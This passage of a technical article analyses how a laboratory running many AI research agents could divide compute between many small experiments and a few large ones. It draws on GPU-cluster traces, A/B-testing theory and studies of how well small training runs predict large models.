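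Small jobs are by far the most common in all three, but a few large ones use most of the GPU-hours. Cancelling every evaluation on Kalos would have freed less than 1 percent of its GPU time. But these small jobs are mostly evaluations, debugging and data preparation, so thousands of agents training small models could use a larger share.

The effect of a job's size on its wait differs between traces. On the university cluster that Sheinberg and colleagues studied, the median wait was nearly two hours for a job with one GPU and two days for a job with several. They suspect that the longer wait partly explains why 95 percent of jobs asked for only one GPU. On Philly, the differences were modest. In one of its largest groups, 10 percent of single-GPU jobs waited at least ten minutes, compared with 25 percent of jobs that needed more than four GPUs.

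On Acme, by contrast, evaluations waited longest, even though they needed the fewest GPUs and ran for the shortest time, because the laboratory reserved most of its chips for pretraining. Researchers also tended to submit evaluations in batches, at low priority. At Meta, the largest runs waited less than average, possibly because the scheduler settings favoured them. Policy therefore heavily affects whether large or small jobs wait longer. At a laboratory that reserves most of its chips for large runs, as Acme's did, agents running many small experiments would probably do most of the waiting.

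A cluster can have long queues and idle chips at the same time. Jeon and colleagues attributed about 80 percent of the waiting time on Philly to fragmentation, where enough GPUs were free but they were scattered across too many servers. When two-thirds of the GPUs were in use, fewer than 4.5 percent of the servers were completely empty. Small jobs often overtook large ones, but in 85 percent of those cases they used idle GPUs without delaying the larger job.

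Fragmentation may still matter on much larger clusters. *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (2026) analyses a recent trace of an Alibaba cluster that grew from 111,321 to 155,410 GPUs while it was recorded. The recorded job requests totalled about 43 percent of the available GPU-hours, but only 30.8 percent of the machines could host an eight-GPU job. Total GPU-hours are therefore a poor predictor of how soon a large experiment can start.

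### What a wait costs

Waiting does the most harm when each experiment depends on the result of the last. On an uncrowded cluster, a researcher who runs ten ten-hour experiments in sequence, with six minutes of preparation before each, finishes in 101 hours, or a little over four days. When 1,000 such researchers share the cluster, the same series takes 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. The cluster finishes 10,000 experiments in that time, so it looks fully productive, but each line of research moves at about a tenth of the speed it would on an uncrowded cluster.

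One researcher can shorten the wait by guessing all ten experiments in advance and submitting them together. If nobody else does this and the scheduler takes jobs in order of arrival, all ten results arrive after about 100 hours. If all 1,000 researchers do it, the queue is ten times as long and everyone waits 1,000 hours. That is the same six weeks as before for ten results, but the researchers have chosen the last nine experiments without seeing the result of the first. Limiting how many jobs each researcher can have in the queue would prevent this.

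Long queues also increase the time lost to small mistakes. Failed jobs on SAKURAONE made up 16.9 percent of all jobs but only 0.3 percent of GPU time, which suggests most crashed early. But a researcher who has waited 90 hours for a run that crashes in its first minute has lost almost four days. Jeon and colleagues recommend trying each job on a small pool of servers, or even a single GPU, before sending it to the main cluster. Agents could do this routinely and check one another's code while they wait.

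Of the 1,000 fast researchers, on average one is preparing an experiment, 100 have one running and 899 are in the queue. A laboratory could suspend the waiting agents so they use no chips for inference, or give them work that needs little compute. The waiting agents could also supply short jobs for backfilling whenever a large run is about to start.

An agent can also reconsider a queued experiment and withdraw it if another researcher's result has since answered the question. With 100 slots and ten-hour runs, each withdrawal lets every experiment further back in the queue start about six minutes sooner. If the agents withdrew 90 of the 899 waiting experiments, the last in line would start nine hours sooner.

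## Many small experiments or few large ones: a model

A laboratory with 899 queued experiments could finish them sooner by making each one smaller. It would then test more ideas on the same chips, but chance would affect each result more. A simple statistical model shows how small to make the experiments.

Suppose the laboratory has n ideas for the same component of a model and can adopt only one. Their true effects follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation τ. If τ is a 1 percent change in training efficiency, about one idea in six improves efficiency by more than 1 percent, and about one in six reduces it by more than 1 percent. The laboratory runs one experiment per idea, all at once, and splits its budget of B GPU-hours equally, so each experiment gets c = B/n GPU-hours. It then adopts the idea with the best result.

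An experiment of size c adds random error with a variance of kτ²/c. Here k is the amount of compute at which random error is as large as the spread of the ideas themselves, no longer the number of ideas per researcher. Doubling an experiment's compute halves the variance, just as repeating the same run from different random starting points and averaging the results would.

The expected gain is

gain = τ × r × m

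where r = 1/√(1 + k/c) is the experiment's fidelity, and m is the expected maximum of n draws from a normal distribution with an average of zero and a spread of one.

The measured results vary because the ideas differ and because of random error, so their spread is τ√(1 + k/c), or τ/r. The best of n results is therefore mτ/r on average, but some of that is luck. With normal distributions, the expected true effect is r² times the measured one, which gives the formula r² × mτ/r = τrm.

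### Ten ideas or a thousand

Take a budget of 1,000 GPU-hours and k = 100.

| Ideas tested | GPU-hours each | r | m | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 0.82 | 1.16 | 0.95τ |
| 10 | 100 | 0.71 | 1.54 | 1.09τ |
| 13 | 77 | 0.66 | 1.67 | 1.10τ |
| 30 | 33 | 0.50 | 2.04 | 1.02τ |
| 100 | 10 | 0.30 | 2.51 | 0.76τ |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.10 | 3.24 | 0.32τ |

The gain is highest at thirteen or fourteen ideas, but the peak is broad, and any number from eight to twenty-five comes within 5 percent of it. At a thousand ideas the laboratory gets less than a third of the best gain. (The winner also looks about a hundred times better than it is, since its measured result averages 33τ.)

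The factor m rises slowly with the number of ideas n, roughly like √(2 ln n), because very large values are rare in a normal distribution. Going from ten ideas to a thousand slightly more than doubles m, and doubling it again would take more than ten billion ideas. Fidelity r falls much faster than m rises. Once random error dominates, r is close to √(c/k) = √(B/kn), so a hundredfold increase in the number of ideas cuts r to a tenth.

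A laboratory with a thousand ideas can test thirteen picked at random and still expect 1.10τ. Under these assumptions, adding researchers who only supply more ideas of the same average quality doesn't lower the expected result, but it raises it only if someone can tell in advance which of their ideas are better.

The best number of ideas to test grows with the budget, but less than proportionally. With 10,000 GPU-hours, it is about fifty, each tested with 200 GPU-hours, and the gain is 1.84τ, two-thirds more than with a tenth of the compute.

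Web companies have faced this trade-off for longer than AI laboratories have. In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of a page to randomly chosen users and compares the results. A company has a limited number of users, just as a laboratory has a limited number of chips, so to test more changes it must try each on fewer people. Microsoft alone runs 100,000 A/B tests a year, according to *Power Analysis Is Essential* (Kohavi, 2026).

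*Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues, 2024) simulated the case where a company can adopt only one of the changes it tests. It found the same rise and fall, because a company that runs too few tests misses very good ideas, and one that runs too many picks a change that tested well by luck. The paper's printed approximation omits a factor of τ². With that factor restored and an average effect of zero, the approximation matches τ × r × m, with √(2 ln n) in place of m.

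### Adopting several ideas

A laboratory can adopt many research results together, such as a better data filter and a better optimiser. If the gains are additive, it should adopt every idea whose expected effect is positive given its test result.

Azevedo, Mao and colleagues (2020), in *The A/B Testing Problem with Gaussian Priors*, derive the value of one such experiment when effects are normal. If the average idea has an effect of μ, which is zero or negative, the expected gain from testing one idea is

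τr × φ(μ/τr) + μ × Φ(μ/τr)

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve at a given point and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. Multiplying by n gives the total. With the same budget and the same k, the totals are:

| Ideas tested | Only the best adopted, average effect zero | All promising ideas adopted, average effect zero | All promising ideas adopted, average effect −0.1τ | All promising ideas adopted, average effect −0.5τ |
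|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09τ | 2.8τ | 2.3τ | 1.0τ |
| 100 | 0.76τ | 12.0τ | 7.7τ | 0.6τ |
| 1,000 | 0.32τ | 39.7τ | 8.2τ | almost 0 |

When the average effect is zero, the total keeps growing, roughly with the square root of n, because choosing by even a very noisy test is slightly better than tossing a coin. But the 39.7τ from a thousand ideas consists of about 500 changes worth 0.08τ each. Any drawback of adopting a change, such as the work of integrating and maintaining it, acts in this formula like a lower average effect. If each adoption subtracts the equivalent of 0.1τ, the thousand ideas yield 8.2τ instead of 39.7τ, and the best number to test is about 400. If each subtracts 0.5τ, the best number is about 26.

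An average effect at or slightly below zero is realistic for a mature product. Microsoft's *Large Scale Experimentation at Bing* (2013) reports that fewer than a third of tested ideas moved the metric they were meant to improve, and that the proportion was lower still at Bing. Sudijono and colleagues found that effects in three testing programmes at Netflix centred near zero.

When the average idea does harm, a very small test is nearly worthless, because its result is too noisy to overturn the presumption against the idea. Azevedo, Mao and colleagues give the example of a firm with 1,000 business units where the average idea lowers revenue by 5 percent, with a spread of 5 points. The value of each additional unit in the test rises until the test has 18 units, then falls. If testing on all 1,000 units would cost 1 percent of revenue, the best test uses 110. A conventional calculation, based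 on 80 percent statistical power to detect a 2.5 percent gain, gives about 890 units, and a test of that size would lose the firm money on average.

Sudijono and colleagues also prove that, when effects are normally distributed and a laboratory can adopt several ideas, the best size for each test doesn't depend on the budget, as long as there are enough ideas to test and enough compute for at least one test of that size. With an average effect of −0.5τ and k = 100, that size is about 38 GPU-hours. A laboratory whose budget doubles should run twice as many tests of that size until it runs out of ideas. If it can adopt only one idea, it should use part of the extra budget to make each test larger.

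For one Netflix programme with a pool of 250 million users, the calculated optimum was several orders of magnitude more tests than the company ran, each with far fewer than the usual several million users. This result assumes that testing is free and that the additional ideas would be as good as the existing ones.

### Rare, very large effects

In a normal distribution, about one idea in a billion is worth 6τ or more. Real research may be less uniform. Suppose that one idea in a hundred is worth 50τ, the rest are as before, and the laboratory can again adopt only one idea. A batch of ten ideas has about a one-in-ten chance of including a 50τ idea, so the expected gain is about 6τ. A batch of a thousand includes about ten of them. Each one-hour test has a random error of about 10τ, but a 50τ effect still stands out, so the expected gain is close to 50τ.

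If the rare ideas are worth 5τ instead, the random error hides them. Testing ten ideas then yields about 1.5τ, and testing a thousand yields about 0.5τ. Splitting the budget a thousand ways is worthwhile only if the rare ideas have effects large enough to detect despite the random error in such small tests.

Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *A/B Testing with Fat Tails*, worked out how common such ideas must be. A preliminary version, *A/B Testing* (2018), contains the theorem and describes their data in detail, though its figures may differ from the published ones. Azevedo and colleagues assume that a company adopts every idea with a positive expected effect, that the average idea does harm, and that the tails of the distribution follow a power law, so the chance of an effect larger than x falls in proportion to x^(−α), where α is the tail coefficient. When α is small, the tails are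 fat and very large effects are relatively common.

The best strategy changes at α = 3. When α is below 3, the first small amount of data used to test an idea is so valuable that the company should test every idea, dividing its data equally if it has little. When α is above 3, that first small amount is worth almost nothing, so a company with little data should test only some of its ideas.

Azevedo and colleagues explain the number 3 with a rough argument, which also works in GPU-hours. The typical random error of a test, its standard error, is proportional to 1/√c. Imagine a laboratory that adopts only ideas whose results are at least five standard errors above average. It will catch almost every idea whose true effect is more than seven standard errors above average. Adding up the value of all ideas beyond that point gives an expected gain per test proportional to c^((α−1)/2). With n tests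 of size B/n, the total is proportional to

n × (B/n)^((α−1)/2)

which, for a fixed budget, grows as n^((3−α)/2). If α is 2, testing four times as many ideas doubles the total gain. If α is 5, it cuts the gain to a quarter. At exactly 3, the number of tests makes no difference.

They then estimated α from 1,466 experiments on Bing, with an average of about 19 million users each. The main measure was the share of searches in which users found what they wanted. Most experiments barely changed it, but the largest measured improvement was 1.5 percent, about 24 standard deviations from the average. The middle half of the results spanned only 0.57 standard deviations, compared with 1.35 in a normal distribution.

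After allowing for random error, Azevedo and colleagues estimate α at 1.15. A distribution with tails that fat has infinite variance, so the spread τ isn't defined. According to their fitted model, a test with one million users would capture 75 percent of the value of one with 20 million, though this is an extrapolation because the smallest experiment in the data had two million users. In the same model, running 20 percent more tests on the same total number of users would raise the total gain by about 18 percent.

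One Bing experiment shows what a fat tail looks like in practice. *The Surprising Power of Online Experiments* (Kohavi and Thomke, 2017) describes how a Microsoft employee proposed a new way of displaying ad headlines in 2012. According to the account quoted on GoodUI, a website about interface tests, program managers gave the idea a low priority, and it waited more than six months until an engineer ran a simple test. Within hours, revenue was so high that it set off an alert for results that look too good to be true. The effect held up in repeated tests over several months. The program managers had missed the idea's value, but even a very small test would probably have detected it.

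But the theorem favours large tests for two measures of long-run user engagement, where the estimates of α were about 4 and 3.8. Bing's engineers consider these measures more important but find them harder to improve. Azevedo and colleagues also warn against applying their Bing results to newer products or to other fields, so an AI laboratory would have to estimate α from its own records.

That estimate is easy to get wrong, because a few false results can make the tail look fat when the true effects are normally distributed. Azevedo and colleagues discarded every experiment that showed signs of a technical fault. In an AI laboratory, a bug that leaks test answers into the training data could produce an equally extreme result, and agents running a thousand tiny experiments could introduce such a bug in any of them.

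### Set-up costs

Some of the compute an experiment takes up, such as idle chip time during debugging and the agent's own inference, doesn't depend on the experiment's size. If set-up takes ten GPU-hours per experiment, splitting a budget of B GPU-hours evenly among n experiments leaves each with B/n − 10 GPU-hours for collecting evidence.

In the example where the laboratory adopts only the best idea, accounting for set-up lowers the best number of ideas to test from thirteen to eleven. At a hundred ideas, set-up would use the whole budget. The change is much larger when the laboratory can adopt every promising idea and the average effect is zero. In that case there was no limit to the number worth testing without set-up, but with it the best number is about 54.

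Set-up costs therefore favour fewer, larger experiments. Sudijono and colleagues found the same effect at Netflix, although at every cost they tried, the best number of tests was still at least several times the number the company ran. Anything that lowers set-up costs moves the optimum back towards many small experiments. Agents can do that if their inference costs less than the idle chip time they prevent.

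### The minimum useful size

So far, the only error in small experiments has been random, and repetition can average it out. But an idea may work on a small model and fail on a large one, or the reverse. For example, a change that prevents unstable training may show no benefit on a model so small that its training was already stable. Repeating the small run would make the laboratory more confident in the wrong answer, because every repetition would have the same error.

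Let ρ be the correlation between the ideas' true effects at the size of the test and their true effects at the scale that matters. If effects have the same spread at both sizes, the gain becomes

gain = τ × ρ × r × m

and the overall fidelity is ρ × r. More repeats bring r closer to one but leave ρ unchanged.

In the example, the best split of the budget gave a gain of 1.10τ. Suppose those 77-hour experiments track large-scale results perfectly, while a much smaller run has a lower ρ. Even without random error, a thousand of the smaller runs would give a gain of 3.24ρτ, which exceeds 1.10τ only if ρ is above 0.34. With a ρ of 0.2, the laboratory would need to screen tens of millions of ideas to match that gain. The minimum useful size is that of the smallest run whose ρ exceeds the required threshold. It depends on how many ideas are available and what else the laboratory could do with the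 compute. How ρ changes with model size must be measured, and a run too small to identify the best idea may still be good enough to discard the worst ones in a first round.

Drug companies face a similar problem when they screen compounds on laboratory models of a disease before trying them in patients. In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Scannell and Bosley (2016) try to explain why the inflation-adjusted cost of developing a new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, despite huge technical advances. They compare the benefit of screening more candidates with that of using a model that better predicts results in patients. A better model can be worth a lot. By the gain formula, if random error is negligible, raising ρ from 0.4 to 0.5 increases the gain as much as screening about 700 candidates instead of 100.

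The Bing results may have the same weakness. The short-run measures that favour small tests are proxies for long-run engagement, so a company that optimises them benefits only from the part of the gain that carries over to long-run engagement.

### Weak points of the model

The formula assumes that ideas succeed or fail independently, but agents built on the same model may propose variations on a few themes. If a factor shared by all the ideas accounts for half of the variance in their true effects, the laboratory can gain only from the half that differs. The expected gain then falls from 1.09τ to 0.63τ for ten ideas and from 0.32τ to 0.16τ for a thousand, and the best number of ideas drops to ten.

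Exact duplicates do less damage if someone notices them. Suppose a laboratory ran a thousand one-hour tests of ten distinct ideas, a hundred tests each. If it averaged the results for each idea, it would get the same 1.09τ as from ten large experiments. It would lose most of that benefit if it treated every test as a separate idea and adopted the best single result.

The model also assumes that the thousandth idea tested is as good, on average, as the tenth. If researchers test their best ideas first, the later ones are worse and the optimum shifts towards fewer, larger experiments. Sudijono and colleagues leave this question open. Azevedo and colleagues had some evidence from Bing that the best ideas are hard to pick in advance. Offline checks there rejected about a fifth of ideas in some areas but seemed to predict little about how ideas performed in live tests. The low priority given to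 the headline idea is further evidence of this. Neither case shows that people can't rank ideas in AI research.

Another simplification is that the laboratory spends its whole budget before it looks at any result. In practice, it could stop weak experiments early and move their compute to the promising ones, which makes starting with many ideas less wasteful.

The laboratory needs to know k and τ to calculate the best number of tests, but a mistake about k does little harm. If the laboratory tests thirteen ideas because it believes k is 100, it loses about 4 percent of the possible gain if k is really 400, and about 6 percent if k is really 25. It could estimate both k and τ from past experiments, and *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) is a practical guide to using many past results to improve the estimate for each one.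 A mistake about the tails would lose far more of the gain, since the best number of experiments could be thirteen or a thousand.

If some experiments are much noisier than others, the best-looking result will tend to come from one of the noisy ones. The laboratory should then shrink each result by its own r² before comparing them. This requires a separate noise estimate for each idea, which a one-hour experiment with no repeats can't provide.

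All of this assumes that one decision-maker divides the budget to maximise the total. *False Positives and Innovation Incentives* (2026) points out that most work on experiment design ignores the self-interest of the people proposing experiments. Sudijono and colleagues describe how, when the average idea does harm, a larger test has a lower bar for adoption, so each experimenter wants a bigger share than the company should give. They found this incentive weak at Netflix, where tests were already so large that extra users hardly changed the chance of passing. It would be much stronger among a thousand agents with one GPU-hour each.

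## What small training runs reveal about large ones

To measure how well small training runs predict large ones, researchers have to train the large models too, so most public studies stop at about one billion parameters. The best evidence concerns the choice of training data.

### Choosing training data

Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, trained models on 25 datasets that differed in their sources, quality filters and removal of repeated text. They used 14 model sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and scored every model on ten multiple-choice tests. They trained each billion-parameter model three times from different random starting points and treated the average score of the three runs as the true result. For each of the 300 pairs of datasets, they then checked whether the dataset that gave better scores in small models also did so in the billion-parameter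 models. They call the share of pairs where it did decision accuracy, which would be 50 percent for random guessing.

Models with 150 million parameters picked the right dataset in about 80 percent of pairs. Each took about 2 percent of the compute of a billion-parameter run, so testing all 25 datasets at the small size costs about half as much as training one large model. If the scores are roughly normal, decision accuracy and the correlation ρ are related by

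decision accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

and 80 percent corresponds to a correlation of about 0.81. By the gain formula, a laboratory that picked its dataset this way would keep about four-fifths of the gain from a perfect test.

The 2 percent figure measures arithmetic operations, and the saving in chip time may be smaller. The whole project took about 820,000 H100-hours, several times the amount expected from its operation counts at the 25 percent utilisation assumed earlier. Small models often leave a large chip partly idle.

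The billion-parameter target models were also small, taking up to 7 × 10²⁰ operations to train, while Epoch AI's low estimate for GPT-4o is 10²⁵. A laboratory that used 150-million-parameter runs to choose data for a model trained with that much compute would be extrapolating over a more than 700,000-fold increase in compute. Magnusson and colleagues tested a fifty-fold increase.

### Which benchmarks can separate models

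Decision accuracy varies greatly between tests. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, small runs ranked datasets consistently while using about 100,000 times less compute than the target run. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the rankings were little better than chance until the models were nearly full size.

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, explain much of this variation with two quantities. Signal is the gap between the best and worst models' scores on a benchmark, divided by the average score. Noise is how much one model's score fluctuates over its last few checkpoints, also relative to the average. Neither alone predicts decision accuracy well, but the ratio of signal to noise has a correlation of 0.79 with it.

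Hard tests barely distinguish small models from one another, because they all fail nearly every question. Heineman and colleagues therefore tried a more sensitive measure, bits per byte, which measures how improbable the correct answer is under the model, adjusted for the answer's length. The probability a model assigns to the correct answer can rise long before the model can produce that answer.

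| Benchmark | Decision accuracy with the usual score | Decision accuracy with bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest continuation) | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 73.3% | 72.7% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 74.3% | 95.7% |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 46.0% | 76.7% |
| Minerva MATH (harder maths problems) | 51.0% | 90.0% |
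| Average score over 30 tests | 77.0% | 83.7% |

These figures are for 150-million-parameter models predicting the ranking of billion-parameter ones. The maths results look better than they are because the formula for decision accuracy applies the same measure at both sizes. It therefore shows which dataset will lead the large model to assign higher probability to correct answers, which isn't quite the same as solving more problems. When Magnusson and colleagues used answer probabilities from small models to predict the large models' actual maths scores, decision accuracy stayed close to chance, though the same method reached about 80 percent for programming. For five benchmarks, including MMLU and HumanEval, decision accuracy exceeded 80 percent with 0.01 percent of the target compute, using models of about ten million parameters.

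Two other improvements require no extra training. Averaging each model's score over its last few checkpoints raised decision accuracy on the 30-test average from 68.9 to 71.3 percent for predictions based on 60-million-parameter models. Keeping only the 16 MMLU subjects with the best signal-to-noise ratio raised decision accuracy on MMLU by 2.6 points. Many of the discarded subjects were probably faulty. Half of the 20 subjects known to have errors in at least 5 percent of their questions were among the 20 with the lowest ratio.

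### How the learning rate changes the winner

Better benchmarks reduce random error, but a small run can also systematically favour the wrong dataset. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) traces one such bias to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model's parameters. Researchers usually train on every dataset with the same settings to keep the comparison fair. But each dataset has its own best learning rate, and the team training the final model will tune it for the chosen dataset.

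Wang and colleagues compared DCLM, a well-known web dataset, with a version of it that had more repeated text removed. DCLM did better at one ordinary learning rate and worse at a slightly higher one.

They explain this with an approximation for a single training step. A step with learning rate η reduces the model's error by roughly

aη − bη²

where a measures how well the dataset points the model in the right direction, and b measures the harm from overshooting. Suppose one dataset has a = 1 and b = 1,000, and another has a = 0.9 and b = 500. At a learning rate of 0.0001, the first improves the model more. Above 0.0002, the second does. With a very small learning rate the overshooting term almost vanishes, so the comparison depends on a alone.

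Wang and colleagues therefore recommend training the small models with learning rates 10 to 100 times lower than usual. Such models learn little, but they rank datasets better. In a test of 23 datasets, rankings from small models trained at standard learning rates had a correlation below 0.75 with rankings from larger models tuned separately for each dataset. At learning rates below 0.0001, the correlation exceeded 0.92. The experiments took more than 20,000 training runs, all on models of up to one billion parameters that saw each piece of text once.

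Wang and colleagues' results are compatible with those of *DataDecide*, which they criticise for using fixed settings. If we again assume normal distributions, rank correlations of 0.75 and 0.92 correspond to decision accuracies of about 78 and 88 percent. The first is close to the 80 percent that Magnusson and colleagues found. A laboratory could tune every small run instead of using a low learning rate, but if tuning takes ten runs per dataset, the laboratory can test only a tenth as many datasets.

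### Methods whose advantage changes with size

Some changes help small models more than large ones. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared AdamW, the standard optimizer (the algorithm that updates a model's parameters at each step), with ten alternatives. Several alternatives had been claimed to make training twice as fast. Wen and colleagues tuned each optimizer separately and measured speedup by how much more data AdamW would need to reach the same result.

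No alternative to AdamW was more than 1.4 times as fast. The best ones reached that speedup on models with about 100 million parameters, but were only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. A curve fitted to 16 runs predicts that Muon, one of the best, would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. That prediction is an extrapolation, and the developers of Kimi K2, a large commercial model, chose a variant of Muon.

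The ranking also depended on the amount of training data. Muon did best when models saw about 20 to 80 tokens per parameter, but the optimizers Soap and Kron overtook it at 160. A proxy run should therefore use a large enough model and match the planned ratio of data to parameters. Comparing runs partway through is also risky, because the optimizers' loss curves can cross near the end as the learning rate falls.

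The opposite pattern, an advantage that grows with scale, may account for most past progress in training methods. By an earlier estimate, better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce that gain by removing well-known improvements from a small model one at a time. Together, these improvements made training less than ten times more efficient.

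They then compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM at several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolated to 2023 compute budgets, the gap grows to about 352 times, even for an early Transformer. That estimate could be far off, because the largest model in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, and LSTMs might do better with more tuning.

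Gundlach and colleagues warn that small experiments can make a transformative idea look modest. A test at the smallest size would have underrated the Transformer, though it would still have picked it easily. They also raise the more worrying possibility that a method could make small models worse and large ones better. A laboratory that screened ideas with small runs would reject such a method.

Most later improvements to the Transformer saved about the same percentage of compute at every size tested, which suggests that small runs can help predict savings at larger sizes. But the sample included only changes that the field had adopted, so it would mostly exclude ideas that worked on small models and failed on large ones.

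### Fitting a trend through several sizes

Researchers can look for a changing advantage by testing each method at several sizes and extrapolating. The usual scaling law is

L(C) = A/C^α + E

where L is the model's loss (its error in predicting text), C is training compute, E is the loss that no amount of compute would remove, and α sets how quickly the rest shrinks. To predict a test score, researchers fit a further curve from loss to score.

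Suppose the removable part of the loss is C^(−0.05) for method X and 1.05 × C^(−0.06) for method Y, where C is compute measured in multiples of the smallest run.

| Compute | Removable loss, method X | Removable loss, method Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.050 |
| 10 | 0.891 | 0.915 |
| 100 | 0.794 | 0.797 |
| 10,000 | 0.631 | 0.604 |

Method X performs better in all three small comparisons, but its lead shrinks from 5 percent to almost nothing, and method Y performs better at 10,000. Running all three sizes takes only 11 percent more compute than running the largest alone. But extrapolation magnifies random error. If each of the six small runs has an error of 1 percent, the predicted difference at 10,000 has an error of about 3 percent, compared with a true difference of only 4 percent.

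This may be why none of the eight scaling-law fitting methods that Magnusson and colleagues tried in *DataDecide* gave more accurate decisions for the same compute than ranking the datasets at one small size. In the range they tested, true crossings were apparently too rare, or too hard to distinguish from noise, to justify the extra runs.

Forecasts of a single model's score can be quite accurate. Heineman and colleagues used models of up to about one billion parameters to predict the scores of a 13-billion-parameter model. The relative error was 2.3 percent for the average of 30 tests, 4.3 percent for MMLU and 38.6 percent for GSM8K. Even a 2 percent error is too large for choosing between two methods whose results differ by 1 percent, unless both forecasts are wrong in the same direction.

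An error in a scaling law can also affect everyone who uses it. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI concluded from small runs that as budgets grow, most of the increase should go into larger models rather than more data. Two years later, the Chinchilla study at DeepMind found that model size and data should grow at the same rate. According to later work that Gundlach and colleagues cite, the earlier result was wrong partly because the runs were so small and because the researchers left some parameters out of their counts. The two rules give similar results at the sizes tested in 2020, but Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 2023 budgets, following the older rule would have wasted nearly three-quarters of the compute.

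### Settings that carry over

A new method can fail at a large size just because its settings are wrong there. The best learning rate usually changes as a model grows wider, meaning that each layer handles more numbers at once. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) credits the standard remedy, maximal update parameterization (μP), to Yang and colleagues, who introduced it in 2021. μP sets each layer's initial parameters and learning rate according to its width, so that training steps change the layer by a similar proportion at every size. A main layer that is eight times as wide gets an eighth of the learning rate. Researchers can then search for the best learning rate on a small model and convert it for the large one, which is called μTransfer.

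In *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026), the best learning rate for a 240-million-parameter model was still the best at 8 billion parameters after this conversion. Trying eight learning rates on the small model takes about a quarter of the compute of one run at the larger size, instead of eight such runs. However, the test used a coarse grid of learning rates and only 1.3 billion tokens, far too few to train an 8-billion-parameter model properly.

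Longer training runs need lower learning rates, according to *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026), which corrects for this with a cube-root rule under which a run eight times as long needs half the learning rate. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites evidence that μTransfer works mainly early in training unless researchers also adjust weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small. In the image models of *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026), settings carried over to wider models but not to a much deeper one.

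These benefits may not require all of μP. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) reports that a single change to the standard setup, in the layer that turns tokens into numbers, made settings carry over about as well as they do with μP. Another approach is to fit a trend to the best settings. Wen and colleagues fitted one using models of up to 520 million parameters. At 1.2 billion parameters, AdamW with the predicted settings came within 0.003 of the best loss found by a full search.

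### Reinforcement learning

Most of this evidence comes from pretraining, where a model learns from every token of text. In reinforcement learning, a model may learn nothing if none of its attempts earns a reward.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) shows how much reinforcement learning depends on how often a model succeeds before training. A 7-billion-parameter model initially produced the target behaviour 3.5 percent of the time, and reinforcement learning raised this to more than 98 percent. A 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same family started at 0.3 percent. If each model makes 16 attempts at a problem, the larger model has a 43 percent chance of at least one success to learn from, while the smaller has about a 5 percent chance.

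Very small models can be useless for testing reinforcement learning methods. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) trained several small models with PPO, a common algorithm, using about 16 GPU-hours in all. Rewards rose clearly for some models with 360 and 410 million parameters, but for one with 70 million, the change was close to zero or negative on every kind of text. A researcher who tested a better algorithm only on that model could easily conclude that the algorithm didn't work.

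Another option is to forecast the rest of a run from its beginning. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) collected 150 reinforcement-learning runs from more than 20 public projects and tested ways of doing this. On the 133 runs it scored, a simple exponential curve did about as well as LC-PFN, a neural network designed for the purpose. These results don't show whether the better of two methods on a small model would also be better on a large one.

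Small models can still help with debugging. *MoE Proxy Models for Low-Cost Failure Reproduction and Diagnosis* (2026) describes shrunken copies of a large model that engineers can use to reproduce faults in its reinforcement learning on far fewer chips. A copy only has to fail in the same way as the original, which is much easier than ranking ideas correctly.

### Does a run ten times smaller teach ten times less?

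Forecasters of automated AI research disagree about how much small training runs reveal about large ones. Some argue that the number of near-frontier runs is what matters, and that below a certain size, researchers learn a tenth as much from a run with a tenth of the compute. Others think small runs keep most of their value.

The disagreement can be expressed with one exponent. If the value of a run is proportional to c^β and the lessons of separate runs add up, then n runs that share a budget B teach an amount proportional to

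n × (B/n)^β = B^β × n^(1−β)

If β is 0.5, researchers learn about three times as much from ten small runs as from one run that uses the whole budget. If β is 1, they learn the same amount either way, so dividing the budget among more researchers gains nothing. If β is 1.5, they learn a third as much from the ten small runs as from the single large one.

People who expect a high β point to abilities that small models lack. Researchers could hardly have developed reasoning models or tool use by experimenting on GPT-2, a 2019 model with at most 1.5 billion parameters, no matter how many copies they trained. The same people also point out that companies test new ideas at close to full size before relying on them, because many ideas that help small models have no effect on large ones or harm them.

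Those who think small runs are informative reply that the compute available for research grew by more than seven orders of magnitude between 2012 and 2025, yet ideas from much smaller models, including the Transformer, are still in use. They argue that most of that earlier work would now be worthless if small runs taught almost nothing about large ones. Skeptics answer that old ideas can stay useful even if finding each new one takes a larger experiment. They add that near-frontier runs have grown along with compute budgets, so the number of such runs a laboratory can do has risen far less than its compute.

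How much a small run reveals depends on the question. In *DataDecide*, cutting compute about fifty-fold left a correlation of 0.81, which implies a β of about 0.05 for choosing data over that range. For reinforcement learning on a model that never succeeds, the value of a run drops to zero. Neither result shows what happens over a 100,000-fold gap, the case the forecasters care about most.

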